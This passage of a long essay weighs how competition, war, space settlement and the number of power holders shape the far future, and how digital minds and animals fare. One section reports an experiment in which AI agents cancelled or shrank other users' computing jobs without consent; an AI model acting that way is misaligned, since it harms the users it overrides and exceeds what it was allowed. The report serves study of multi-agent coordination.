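Competition could also drive the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi calls such a future "evolutionary" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it.

The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, so most people would probably have rejected the change. But nobody could have stopped it worldwide.

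Digital minds could change much faster. If their owners can copy and modify them, the versions that work hardest will multiply, whether they love their work or are terrified of falling short. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that replace parts of themselves with more efficient modules until none of them is conscious, though the economy could keep growing. He thinks a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed, for example through taxes and subsidies.

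Competition seems much weaker than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make these countries richer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure might not last. First, if fixed resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push people back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient institutions, but competition may have time to do so once technology stops advancing.

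Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or defences so strong that people can ignore their competitors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, then, setting extinction aside,

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. If each is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. To get the bound below 1%, someone equally confident in all three safeguards would have to be nearly 80% sure of each.

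An evolutionary future could still contain a lot of good, as today's world does, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be. But if near-best futures are as narrow a target as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, competition is unlikely to produce one by accident.

### Races for the galaxies

Space settlement could be an extreme case. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" to found new colonies. Nobody can enforce claims to unsettled oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. In simplified form, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

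G = R/(C × A),

where R is the resources available for launching seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that colonists must launch for one to survive the journey.

If G is above 1, some colonists can leave sooner or travel farther and still replace themselves, and their descendants will pull ahead of everyone else's. The frontier therefore speeds up until G falls to 1. At that point, a colony that launches 1,000 seeds has one surviving successor on average. A colony that used half its resources for anything else would launch 500 seeds and have half a successor on average. If its descendants did the same, their expected number at the frontier after ten generations would be about 0.001. The settlers who remain at the frontier are therefore those who devote everything to settling, whatever the first colonists wanted.

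Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists left behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. But the model assumes independent colonies, values that vary or change, and enough time for selection to dominate. Hanson (2008) later says that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

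Selection also needs many generations, and there might be very few. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, builds on earlier work suggesting that a civilisation could send probes to every reachable galaxy using a small fraction of one solar system's resources. If it turns a fraction f of the available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. With f at 60%, probes travel at 80% of light speed. With f at 10%, they travel at 99.5%, but there are only a sixth as many. Beyond a certain point, burning more resources buys very little speed.

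Even a short race could have a very unequal outcome. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans. The group with more resources sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations at higher speed and gets everything, so a group with 51% of the resources could shut out a group with 49%. The weaker group's best hope might be to launch early and in secret. But if technology is still improving, a later launch can arrive first. Over a billion light years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises a probe's speed by more than about a billionth of the speed of light.

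People with good values might also be able to race as hard as anyone else and pursue their real aims afterwards. If carrying instructions for building flourishing societies slowed a probe by one part in a billion, it would arrive only about ten years late after travelling ten billion light years. Assadi considers this strategy possible if settlers eventually become safe from attack, perhaps because the expansion of the universe has carried their rivals out of reach. The settlers would need great patience, and their values would have to survive the race. This could be much easier for AI systems with stable goals and error-corrected memories than for a long line of human generations. Hanson's result is much less threatening if settlers can make long jumps and preserve their values, although they might still use up a lot of resources on the way.

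### The arithmetic of contests

A model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 shows how much rivals can waste by fighting over a prize. N equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one rival spends x and the others spend Y in total, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending another dollar pays until the extra chance of winning is worth exactly a dollar:

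V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

When all the rivals spend the same amount, Y is (N − 1)x, so each spends V(N − 1)/N², and together they spend

V(N − 1)/N.

Two rivals together spend 50% of the prize's value, ten spend 90%, and a hundred spend 99%. The formula also applies if rivals divide the prize in proportion to their spending, since a 10% share is worth the same as a 10% chance of the whole prize to a rival whose values are linear in the amount won.

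The waste depends on how strongly spending affects who wins. Suppose N rivals compete for a prize, and each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its spending raised to the power τ. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that the rivals together spend a fraction τ(N − 1)/N of the prize's value, as long as this fraction is at most 100%.

| Rivals | Spending has no effect (τ = 0) | Weak effect (τ = 0.5) | Basic model (τ = 1) | Strong effect (τ = 2) |
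| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 45% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 49.5% | 99% | 100% |

Rivals could waste a larger fraction of the prize when the prize is bigger. In the basic model, the fraction is the same whatever the size of the prize. But *Success functions in large contests* (2024) gives an example with many contestants in which the resources each uses rise with the square of effort, and the fraction wasted grows in proportion to the prize.

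The first column of the table shows why secure property rights remove the waste. If everyone's share is fixed and spending can't change it, nobody gains by spending. Strong defence has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker must spend c times as much as the defender to have the same effect. In the basic model with two rivals, they together spend

2c/(1 + c)²

of the prize. When c is 1, they spend half. When c is 100, they spend about 2%, and the defender keeps the prize 99% of the time. Galaxies might be easy to defend in this way. Sandberg suggests that owners could destroy their resources rather than let an invader have them, so an attack would be a net loss. This wouldn't deter someone who wanted to stop what the owners were doing, and it wouldn't prevent a race for galaxies that nobody had claimed yet.

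The contest model also assumes that the spending has no other use and that the rivals can't make a deal. Under those assumptions, fighting can cancel the gains from moral trade. In the earlier model in which one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and another is a rival, 100 power holders had an expected value of about 1%. If each had a separate army and they fought over everything before trading, only a hundredth of this would remain, leaving 0.01%, the same as with a lone ruler. With 10,000 separate armies, the expected value would fall from 43% to 0.004%.

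But if the same 10,000 people lived in two rival states, the states would waste half the resources and the expected value would be about 22%. If they lived under one government that prevented fighting, the expected value would stay at 43%. This kind of waste depends on the number of armies rather than the number of power holders. The calculation also overstates the danger, because easygoers have little reason to fight over distant galaxies.

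### Why rational rivals fight

Fighting is puzzling when both sides could do better by making a deal. Suppose two states dispute 100 galaxies. The first has a 60% chance of winning them all in a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of ten galaxies by fighting. On average, war leaves the first state with 50 galaxies and the second with 30. Any peaceful split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree: private information, an inability to commit, and stakes that they can't divide. Assadi uses Fearon's analysis to ask whether future technology would make agreement easier.

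**Private information.** Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If the first state thinks its chance of winning is 80% and the second thinks it is 40%, the first will demand at least 70 galaxies and the second will offer at most 50. Revealing the evidence may be dangerous. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy.

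AI and cryptography could help leaders prove particular facts without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was, and AI decision-makers might be easier to inspect than human ones. Better AI advisers could correct honest mistakes, such as some leaders' belief in 1914 that they were starting a limited war. But deception could also improve, so AI would ease this problem only if verification stayed ahead of it.

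**Inability to commit.** Even if both sides agree on the odds, a 60–40 split may not last. The first state could use its 60 galaxies to grow stronger and then demand more, with no higher authority to hold it to the original deal. Possible solutions include deposits that states lose if they cheat, and robots that both sides build to enforce a treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show one another their code and prove that they will keep their promises.

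Assadi doubts this would be easy. Modern AI systems consist of vast networks of numbers, which may be no more transparent to the systems themselves than our brains are to us. Jointly built machines could also contain hidden sabotage. In a 2015 programming contest about a fictional disarmament treaty, entrants wrote innocent-looking software that secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fake weapons.

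AI could also make commitment harder by shifting power suddenly. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. Its rivals might prefer to fight before that happened, because they couldn't trust its promises about how it would behave afterwards. This danger is greatest during a race to control AI, before machines that can reliably enforce treaties are likely to exist.

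**Indivisible stakes.** Two claimants can't share a throne. They could hold a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war, and AI could help them run it fairly. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, which brings back the commitment problem. Galaxies are easy to divide, so this is probably the least important of the three explanations for conflict over cosmic resources. Control of a single world government would be much harder to divide.

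Greater wealth might also reduce conflict. A richer neighbour is a more tempting target, but people with easily satisfied values gain less from taking more once they have plenty. If they already had a million galaxies, they would have almost nothing to gain from war. People with linear values gain as much from each extra galaxy as from the last, so abundance alone wouldn't keep the peace between them.

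### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether AI representatives coordinate well. It compared a single AI agent serving a whole group of users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The experiments tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In every setting, the users wanted different things from a resource too small to satisfy them all.

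In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the second, four programmers needed their fixes tested and merged before a software release. In the third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and an agent succeeded if it booked the patient in time and rebooked the person whose appointment it took. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value of completed work as a share of the best possible result, and the third shows the success rate.

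| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a particular request, such as to pay more so others could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

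Many of the failures had little to do with conflicting aims. As computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the fourth setting, teams nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before receiving it. Some behaviour looked more like conflict. In the computing setting, agents from two other model families cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so seizing resources sometimes helped the group while harming the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

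Even agents with the same aim can fail to coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using the model Sol completed an average of 6 out of 8 jobs when they all had the same information. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Too many identical agents had made the same choice, and giving them different numbers helped them choose differently. A small group of like-minded rulers could have similar trouble coordinating.

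These experiments are weak evidence about states or galaxies. The agents had no courts, no long history of dealing with one another and no way to punish cheats. States have diplomats and years to negotiate, but they also have armies and much stronger reasons to deceive. More importantly, the single agent was trying to serve everyone. The results are therefore some evidence for an impartial central authority, but they are very little evidence about a dictator who wants the galaxies for himself.

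Better shared rules removed much of the waste while letting each user keep a separate representative. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the separate clinic agents clearer rules, such as never offering an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, their success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, both higher than for the single agent without those rules. In the fourth setting, a check that stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

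### Many values under one constitution

Since a singleton can represent everyone, people with very different values could share one constitution. Bostrom suggests the singleton might be an almost invisible enforcer that guaranteed only security and a few other background conditions, while people pursued their own goals. A shared authority could protect everyone's galaxies, stop anyone from destroying everything, and collect taxes for shared goods that free-riders wouldn't fund.

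Coordination may not require a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved along one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also worked together to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a fisher can easily see a boat in the wrong place, whereas nobody could quickly detect or punish cheating in a galaxy a million light years away. An agreement over distant galaxies would probably need enforcement that travelled with the settlers.

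### When there is no rival to correct mistakes

A constitution can decay, or a faction can capture it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. Bostrom acknowledges that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it stay in power, because avoiding all change is a simple rule.

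A simple model shows how much correction could matter. Suppose any government has a 0.1% chance per century of turning bad. A singleton that can never recover has an even chance of having turned bad within about 69,000 years, and over a long enough period it almost certainly will. Now suppose there are many states, and rivals give each bad one a 1% chance per century of recovering. In the long run, the fraction of states that are bad settles at

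0.1/(0.1 + 1),

or about 9%. If bad governments produce nothing of value, the divided world would eventually do better than the singleton even if it wasted most of its resources on conflict, because the singleton would almost certainly have turned bad for good.

The model overstates the benefits of rivalry, because competitors check incompetence much more reliably than cruelty. A state that ruins its economy may fall behind, but one that exploits digital minds efficiently may pull ahead, and others may copy it. A singleton could also reproduce some of the benefits of rivalry. Bostrom suggests that it might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its borders, and people could be free to move between them. Obedient AI could lower the risk of capture by enforcing the constitution, but it could also preserve any mistakes in it.

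### The cost of becoming sole ruler

Comparing a peaceful singleton with a warring world leaves out how the singleton came to exist. Bostrom warns that creating one by force could bring losses and risks if its opponents are powerful, although trying to prevent one can bring losses too. Suppose a divided world would waste 20% of its resources for ever. Even if a conqueror would use the galaxies as well as the divided powers would, a war to unite the world is worth fighting only if it destroys less than 20% of the future's expected value, so a war with a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction would not be worth fighting.

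The contest model also applies to the struggle for sole rule, which is the largest possible prize and so gives contenders the strongest reason to fight. If ten equal contenders compete for everything, they waste 90% of it. If a settlement guarantees that 90% of resources will be shared out whoever wins, they compete for only the remaining 10% and waste 9% of the total. Guaranteed shares can therefore reduce conflict before a singleton forms, provided the winner can't take them back.

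## Beings with no share of power

Even a settlement that guaranteed every living person a share of the galaxies would leave out most of the beings it affected. Animals can't own galaxies or vote on how people use them. Future people don't exist yet. If some AI systems are or become conscious, they will start out as somebody's property. Narrower control would also leave out most humans. If a dozen people controlled everything, they could ignore the objections of the other eight billion.

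Future people usually gain a share of power eventually, because rulers and voters die and others inherit their power. Lock-in would leave everyone born later subject to decisions they had no part in. Those decisions might also prevent other people from ever being born, and Forethought points out that people who never exist can't object.

Beings with no share of power could greatly outnumber those who have one. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy eight billion humans need would support 960 billion digital minds. On any moral view that counts such minds, their treatment could matter more to the value of the future than anything that happens to the power holders.

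### Concern and usefulness

Beings without power can be protected only if the powerful care about them or need them. Being needed helps only those who can refuse to cooperate. Factory workers can strike for better pay, but chickens gain nothing from being just as necessary to the chicken industry. Usefulness can also end, even for animals that people treat fairly well. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

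Advanced AI could do the same to human workers. Shulman and Bostrom describe an economy in which firms keep adding digital workers until wages barely cover the cost of running one more. Humans might be unable to live on such wages, and those without property would then need charity or state support. Forethought adds that liberal and egalitarian values may have spread partly because societies that held them did better economically. If so, there is little reason to expect those values to last once human labour has no economic value.

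Digital minds would be extremely useful, but they might be no better protected than chickens. Their designers could build them never to complain, and even to enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad for them. Demand for their work would then increase their numbers without giving them any bargaining power, so their treatment would depend on whether somebody with power cared about them.

### What a caring minority can afford

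A sole ruler's attitude decides how everyone treats beings with no share of power. Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled Japan as shogun from 1680 to 1709, made it a crime to hurt dogs and many other animals, and his officials executed some offenders. His successor dropped most of these laws soon after Tsunayoshi's death. Either shogun could have made his policy permanent if he had been able to bind his successors.

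With many power holders, the outcome for powerless beings depends on how much those who exploit them would want in return for stopping. Suppose 100 people each own 100 galaxies. Five of them want to end the exploitation of digital minds everywhere, and care about this more than anything else. The other 95 benefit from exploitation, but each would give it up for enough extra galaxies.

If each of the 95 wants one extra galaxy, the five can protect every digital mind by giving up 95 of their 500 galaxies. If each wants 20, full protection would take 1,900 galaxies, and the five have only enough to trade with 25 owners. The table shows the expected share of galaxies in which digital minds would be safe.

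| Who decides | Price of 1 galaxy per owner | Price of 20 galaxies per owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of the 100, chosen at random | 5% | 5% |
| Each owner, without trade | 5% | 5% |
| Each owner, with trade | 100% | 30% |

The five can protect everyone if each of the other 95 owners would give up exploitation for at most 500/95, or about 5.3, galaxies. Winning a vote on a universal ban would take fewer galaxies, because they need only 46 more votes and can leave the other 49 owners uncompensated. If owners want one galaxy per vote, the five would need 46 galaxies. If owners want 20, the total rises to 920, which is more than the 500 the five have, so the majority would keep exploitation legal.

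In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on the extrapolated volitions of living humans, meaning their better-informed wishes, wherever these agree. Strong wishes would count for more than weak ones. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with such an AI, so even a small group that was strongly opposed should be able to prevent it. It is plausible that people would gain little from eating real meat if AI can make a perfect substitute, but less plausible that those who want real servants or subjects would gain little from having them. Yudkowsky also considers a world in which 90% of people would enjoy ruling over artificial beings so much that no minority could outweigh them.

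Exploitation also does not always expand to fill the available territory the way it does in the example. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, or roughly nine a year for each living person. A sole ruler who cared nothing for chickens and supplied nobody else with meat would need only about nine a year. Spreading power would then increase the number of victims, as it does with the petty tyrants who each want 1,000 victims.

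### Slavery, suffrage and factory farms

The history of slavery fits the idea that price matters. When Britain's Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire, it paid the owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output, for freeing about 800,000 people, and paid the freed people nothing. In 1860, the four million people enslaved in the United States had a market value of around $3 billion, more than half of a year's national output. Nobody bought out their owners, and slavery there ended only after a civil war.

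Giving more people power can entrench exploitation if those people benefit from it. Most white American men could vote by the Civil War, yet slavery persisted in the South. Only a few per cent of Britain's population could vote when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Who profited may have mattered more than how many could vote. About three in ten white families in the states that formed the Confederacy owned slaves, whereas few British voters did.

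Two countries are too few to prove the point, and British abolition also had causes other than people of conscience being willing to pay for it. Enslaved people won their freedom in Haiti, and a large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass wrote books that changed minds. Britain then used its navy and diplomats to push other countries into giving up the slave trade, so one powerful state spread the reform faster than separate national debates would have.

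Women's suffrage is an example of people with power voting to share it. Swiss men rejected votes for women in national elections by two to one in 1959, then approved them by almost the same margin in 1971. Swiss women had campaigned and argued with male voters throughout those years and for many decades before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that much past progress against discrimination and cruelty depended on pressure from the victims, who could persuade, protest, strike and build movements. Farmed animals can't do any of this, and factory farming grew over the same period in which slavery ended and the vote spread. It didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were sending more than 70 billion land animals to slaughter each year.

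Democracies have done little to stop this, though voters sometimes support modest protections. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters backed minimum space requirements for hens, pigs and calves. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to phase out factory farming. The cheaper measure passed and the more expensive one failed, as the example would predict, although Californians and the Swiss may also differ in how much they care about animals. Autocracies farm animals in much the same way, so factory farming is evidence that humans neglect animals, and weaker evidence that democracy is worse for animals than dictatorship.

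### Whose wishes should count?

The designers of a powerful AI could make it directly give weight to the interests of excluded beings, instead of relying on a minority's goodwill. Yudkowsky opposes doing this for animals for three reasons. First, people might be wrong that animals matter morally, and if they are right, an AI that worked out what humans would want after more thought would discover this anyway. Second, an animal whose understanding was vastly enhanced might want something terrible, such as to rule over other suffering animals. Third, including animals would favour people who care about them over people who don't, and those who care can use their own share of influence on the animals' behalf.

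Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons would also justify counting only the people who built the AI. The builders could say that other people's enhanced wishes might be horrible, and that their own wishes would include everyone else if that turned out to be right. His case for counting all living humans and no one else therefore depends on the third reason, which is partly about avoiding conflict, since humans left out of the plan might fight it and animals won't.

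But Yudkowsky would include infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, even though they couldn't fight it either. He thinks that ignoring powerless living people would be unfair, that they will be present in the future, and that their relatives might object. Moret replies in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that it is just as unfair to ignore powerless animals, which an AI's decisions could harm as badly.

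Moret compares Yudkowsky's plan to one that counts only the wishes of men. Perhaps men would decide, after enough thought, to give women's interests equal weight, but few people would want to rely on that. Even fewer would if men had a record of treating women as humans treat farmed animals. The comparison is a strong reply to the first reason because it shows how much the excluded could lose if enhanced reflection doesn't work as expected.

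*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) considers a case in which only 20% of people turn out to be nice, and the other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. Such a rule wouldn't harm the majority. Yudkowsky still opposed building a list of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He suggested instead that someone might look at the result and have the power to switch the AI off.

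In his later version, the AI would first work out what everyone would want, and then whether the people who contributed to the project would, on reflection, find that too horrible to allow. If they would, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI would shut down. This might protect artificial beings from a cruel majority, but it would give a very small group a veto, and the artificial beings would still have no say.

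### Counting every sentient being

Moret proposes instead that the AI act on what all sentient beings would want after the same kind of enhancement, including any being with a real chance of sentience. If someone created suffering digital minds, those minds' wishes would count as soon as they existed, and their desire to stop suffering would be overwhelming. Moret gives the same answer to Yudkowsky's worry about predators, since the wishes of their prey would count too.

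Moret wants the AI to consult only the beings that exist at the time. If it instead tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could do this most easily by creating vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes and satisfying those. Under Moret's rule, existing beings would know that any newcomers would get a say, so they could refuse to create them. This stops the AI from creating beings just because they are easy to satisfy, but a majority of existing beings could still create allies to outnumber the rest.

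Even without digital minds, humans would have almost no influence if every insect had the same weight as a human because it might be sentient. There may be around ten quintillion insects alive, or more than a billion for each human. Giving insects less weight would preserve human influence, but somebody would have to choose the weights, most likely humans with a stake in the result.

Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build such an AI. An AI that cared about digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering, whereas a less ambitious AI might never have created them. People who wanted only humans to count might also resist so strongly that animals ended up worse off. These doubts apply most to giving animals a direct say before anyone knows how to interpret their wishes, and much less to a simple ban on cruelty, which doesn't require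 a theory of what an enhanced animal would want.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply as fast as firms could build computers. If there were a million of them, each with a vote, and their number doubled every month, they could outvote humans in just over a year.

Giving every digital mind an equal vote could concentrate power in the companies that own the most computers, rather than in the minds themselves. Anyone who could afford the hardware could make enough copies of a loyal mind to win a majority. Dividing one vote among all the copies would remove the incentive to copy minds for votes, but each of a million copies would then have only a millionth of a vote, although each could suffer as much as the original.

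Counting interests instead of votes doesn't solve the problem. Digital minds might think so much faster than humans that each would live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Their designers could give them far more intense pleasures than humans have, or wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, such minds could have a claim to nearly everything. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring these claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humans.

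One way to limit the claims is to weight each party's interests by its bargaining power, as in a negotiated deal. Shulman and Bostrom object that this comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable. A better compromise may be to protect digital minds without giving them votes or a share of the resources in space. A universal ban on torture could cover them, much as laws protect infants today. Limits on how many minds anyone may create would also be easier to enforce before the minds exist than afterwards, when reducing their number might mean killing them.

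### The 2026 dispute over AI welfare

A few companies already make such decisions about beings whose moral status is uncertain. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that users of its Claude models could no longer subject them to "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior". Goa (2026) reports in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the rule took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases. Users can still swear at Claude in frustration, write dark fiction with it or test it for research. Anthropic enforces the rule with a tool it introduced in August 2025, which lets some models end a conversation. Anthropic hasn't published how often the models use it.

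Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had attacked Anthropic's approach a few weeks earlier in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He says flatly that AIs are not conscious and cannot suffer, but he worries more about control. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman thinks an AI that learns it may be conscious could come to expect rights and freedoms, and might then be impossible to control. Microsoft won't adopt similar protections, and Suleyman will oppose them for as long as he holds his post, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

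Suleyman's argument about control applies mainly to what Anthropic tells Claude in training. It is much weaker against a rule about how users behave, because a company could adopt such a rule without telling its models that they might be conscious. His claim that AIs are not conscious would count against both, but he states it with far more confidence than the evidence supports.

Asking AI models whether they are conscious doesn't settle the question. Goa notes that Claude Opus 4.6 put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20%, close to the 15% that the Anthropic researcher Kyle Fish had estimated in 2025. But a company's training shapes what its models say about themselves. A model could learn to describe suffering it doesn't feel, or to deny suffering it does feel. Victims of past injustices could at least give testimony that their oppressors hadn't written, but conscious AI systems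 might be unable to.

Very few people have a say in either company's policy. Goa reports that Pope Leo XIV has also rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. He leads a church of about 1.4 billion people, but he has no more control over these policies than any other outsider. Having two companies in charge instead of one at least means that their models don't all get the same treatment, but if AI systems can suffer, a rule at one company doesn't protect those at the other.

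Anthropic's rule also costs the company very little, since hardly any customers want to torment a chatbot. Other protections would cost much more. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if firms treated digital minds as they treat software today, they would constantly delete old versions to make room for better ones, so enormous numbers of minds would have very short lives. A company that kept its obsolete minds running would have to pay for the hardware, and its competitors could undercut it.

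## Estimates of how many power holders are enough

Some of these considerations favour more power holders and others favour fewer. Forethought's essay on moral diversity weighs several of them and concludes that about 10,000 to 1 million power holders would be best, if any two of them differ as much as two randomly chosen living people. This estimate is based only on how well each number serves the goal of a near-best future.

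| Consideration | Where it levels off or turns | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare good actors | Levels off at about 1 million | They can trade, and most others don't want the same galaxies |
| Moral public goods | Levels off at about 1 million | People can coordinate through taxes or deals |
| Equals who challenge one another | Most of the gain comes by 10 to 100 | Power holders spend time together |
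| Champions of neglected values | Levels off at about 10,000 | Others would accept their insights |
| Rare destroyers | Risk grows until about 100 million | One person can ruin everything |
| Good actors and destroyers together | Extra people do harm beyond about 10,000 | As for each separately |

Forethought combines the rows into an overall range using judgement rather than a formula. It gives destroyers less weight than the other considerations because it doubts that one person could destroy most of the future's value.

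### Why the first hundred count for so much

Most of Forethought's inputs are guesses that span many orders of magnitude. For example, its guess for m, the weight people give a shared good relative to their private projects, runs from one in a million to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely. At least 1/m people have to take part, so the chance that N people are enough is

log₁₀(N)/6.

This chance is 33% for 100 people, 67% for 10,000 and 100% for a million. Going from one power holder to 100 raises it as much as going from 10,000 to a million, so each added person raises it 10,000 times as much, on average, in the first case as in the second.

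The curve is smooth only because nobody knows m. If m were known to be one in 5,000, the curve would stay flat for the first 4,999 people and jump at the 5,000th, who would make the deal possible.

Cotton-Barratt describes a similar pattern in research. If nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it grows with the logarithm of the resources spent. He expects this rule to hold over a wide middle range and to fail at both ends. He suggests, as a rough test, that someone is uncertain enough for the rule to apply if they give no single factor of ten more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. Under Forethought's guess about m, each factor of ten has about a 17% chance.

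Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* also recommends spreading guesses over orders of magnitude when a probability is very uncertain. Someone who has no idea what proportion of people have good values would be far too confident if they treated every percentage as equally likely, because they would then be 99% sure that the proportion was above 1%.

The same approach works for rare good actors. In the model of moral trade, bodhisattvas would put distant galaxies to the best use, and rivals want those galaxies for something else. If the two are equally common, at a rate of p each, the expected value is

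E[V] = ½ × [1 − (1 − 2p)^N].

Forethought puts p between one in a million and one in four. The third column of the table averages the formula over that range, with each factor of ten equally likely. The last two columns also account for destroyers, whose rate Forethought estimates at between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. These two columns use different probabilities that technology would let one destroyer ruin everything.

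| Power holders | Chance of being enough to fund a shared good | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, 10% chance that one could succeed | Expected value, one would certainly succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 33% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 37% | 36% | 33% |
| 1 million | 100% | 50% | 47% | 22% |
| 100 million | 100% | 50% | 45% | 1% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 50% | 45% | about 0% |

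The best number of power holders is a little under 20,000 if one destroyer would certainly succeed, and about a million if there is only a 10% chance that one could. These figures roughly match the two ends of Forethought's range.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The guess about how common bodhisattvas are may give too much weight to the extremes. The rate is the product of three guesses, for commitment, reflection and starting intuitions, so it is one in a million only if all three are at their lowest. If the three vary independently, with each factor of ten in each range equally likely, the true rate has about a two-thirds chance of being between one in 20,000 and one in 200. Without destroyers, the expected value is then 0.4% with one power holder, 13% with 100, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. Most of the gain comes between 100 and 10,000, which supports the lower end of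 Forethought's range.

If rivals are far more common than bodhisattvas, the benefit from rare good actors is smaller and levels off sooner, when the number of power holders is roughly one divided by the rate of rivals. Forethought expects it to level off at 100,000 to a million power holders if the two rates are within one to three orders of magnitude of each other. That estimate looks too high, because if there were always a thousand rivals for each bodhisattva, the formula would level off within a few thousand power holders, at an expected value of about 0.1%. The best number might still be near a million, but the case for a group that large would then depend on moral public goods, which rivals could fund together if they all valued them slightly.

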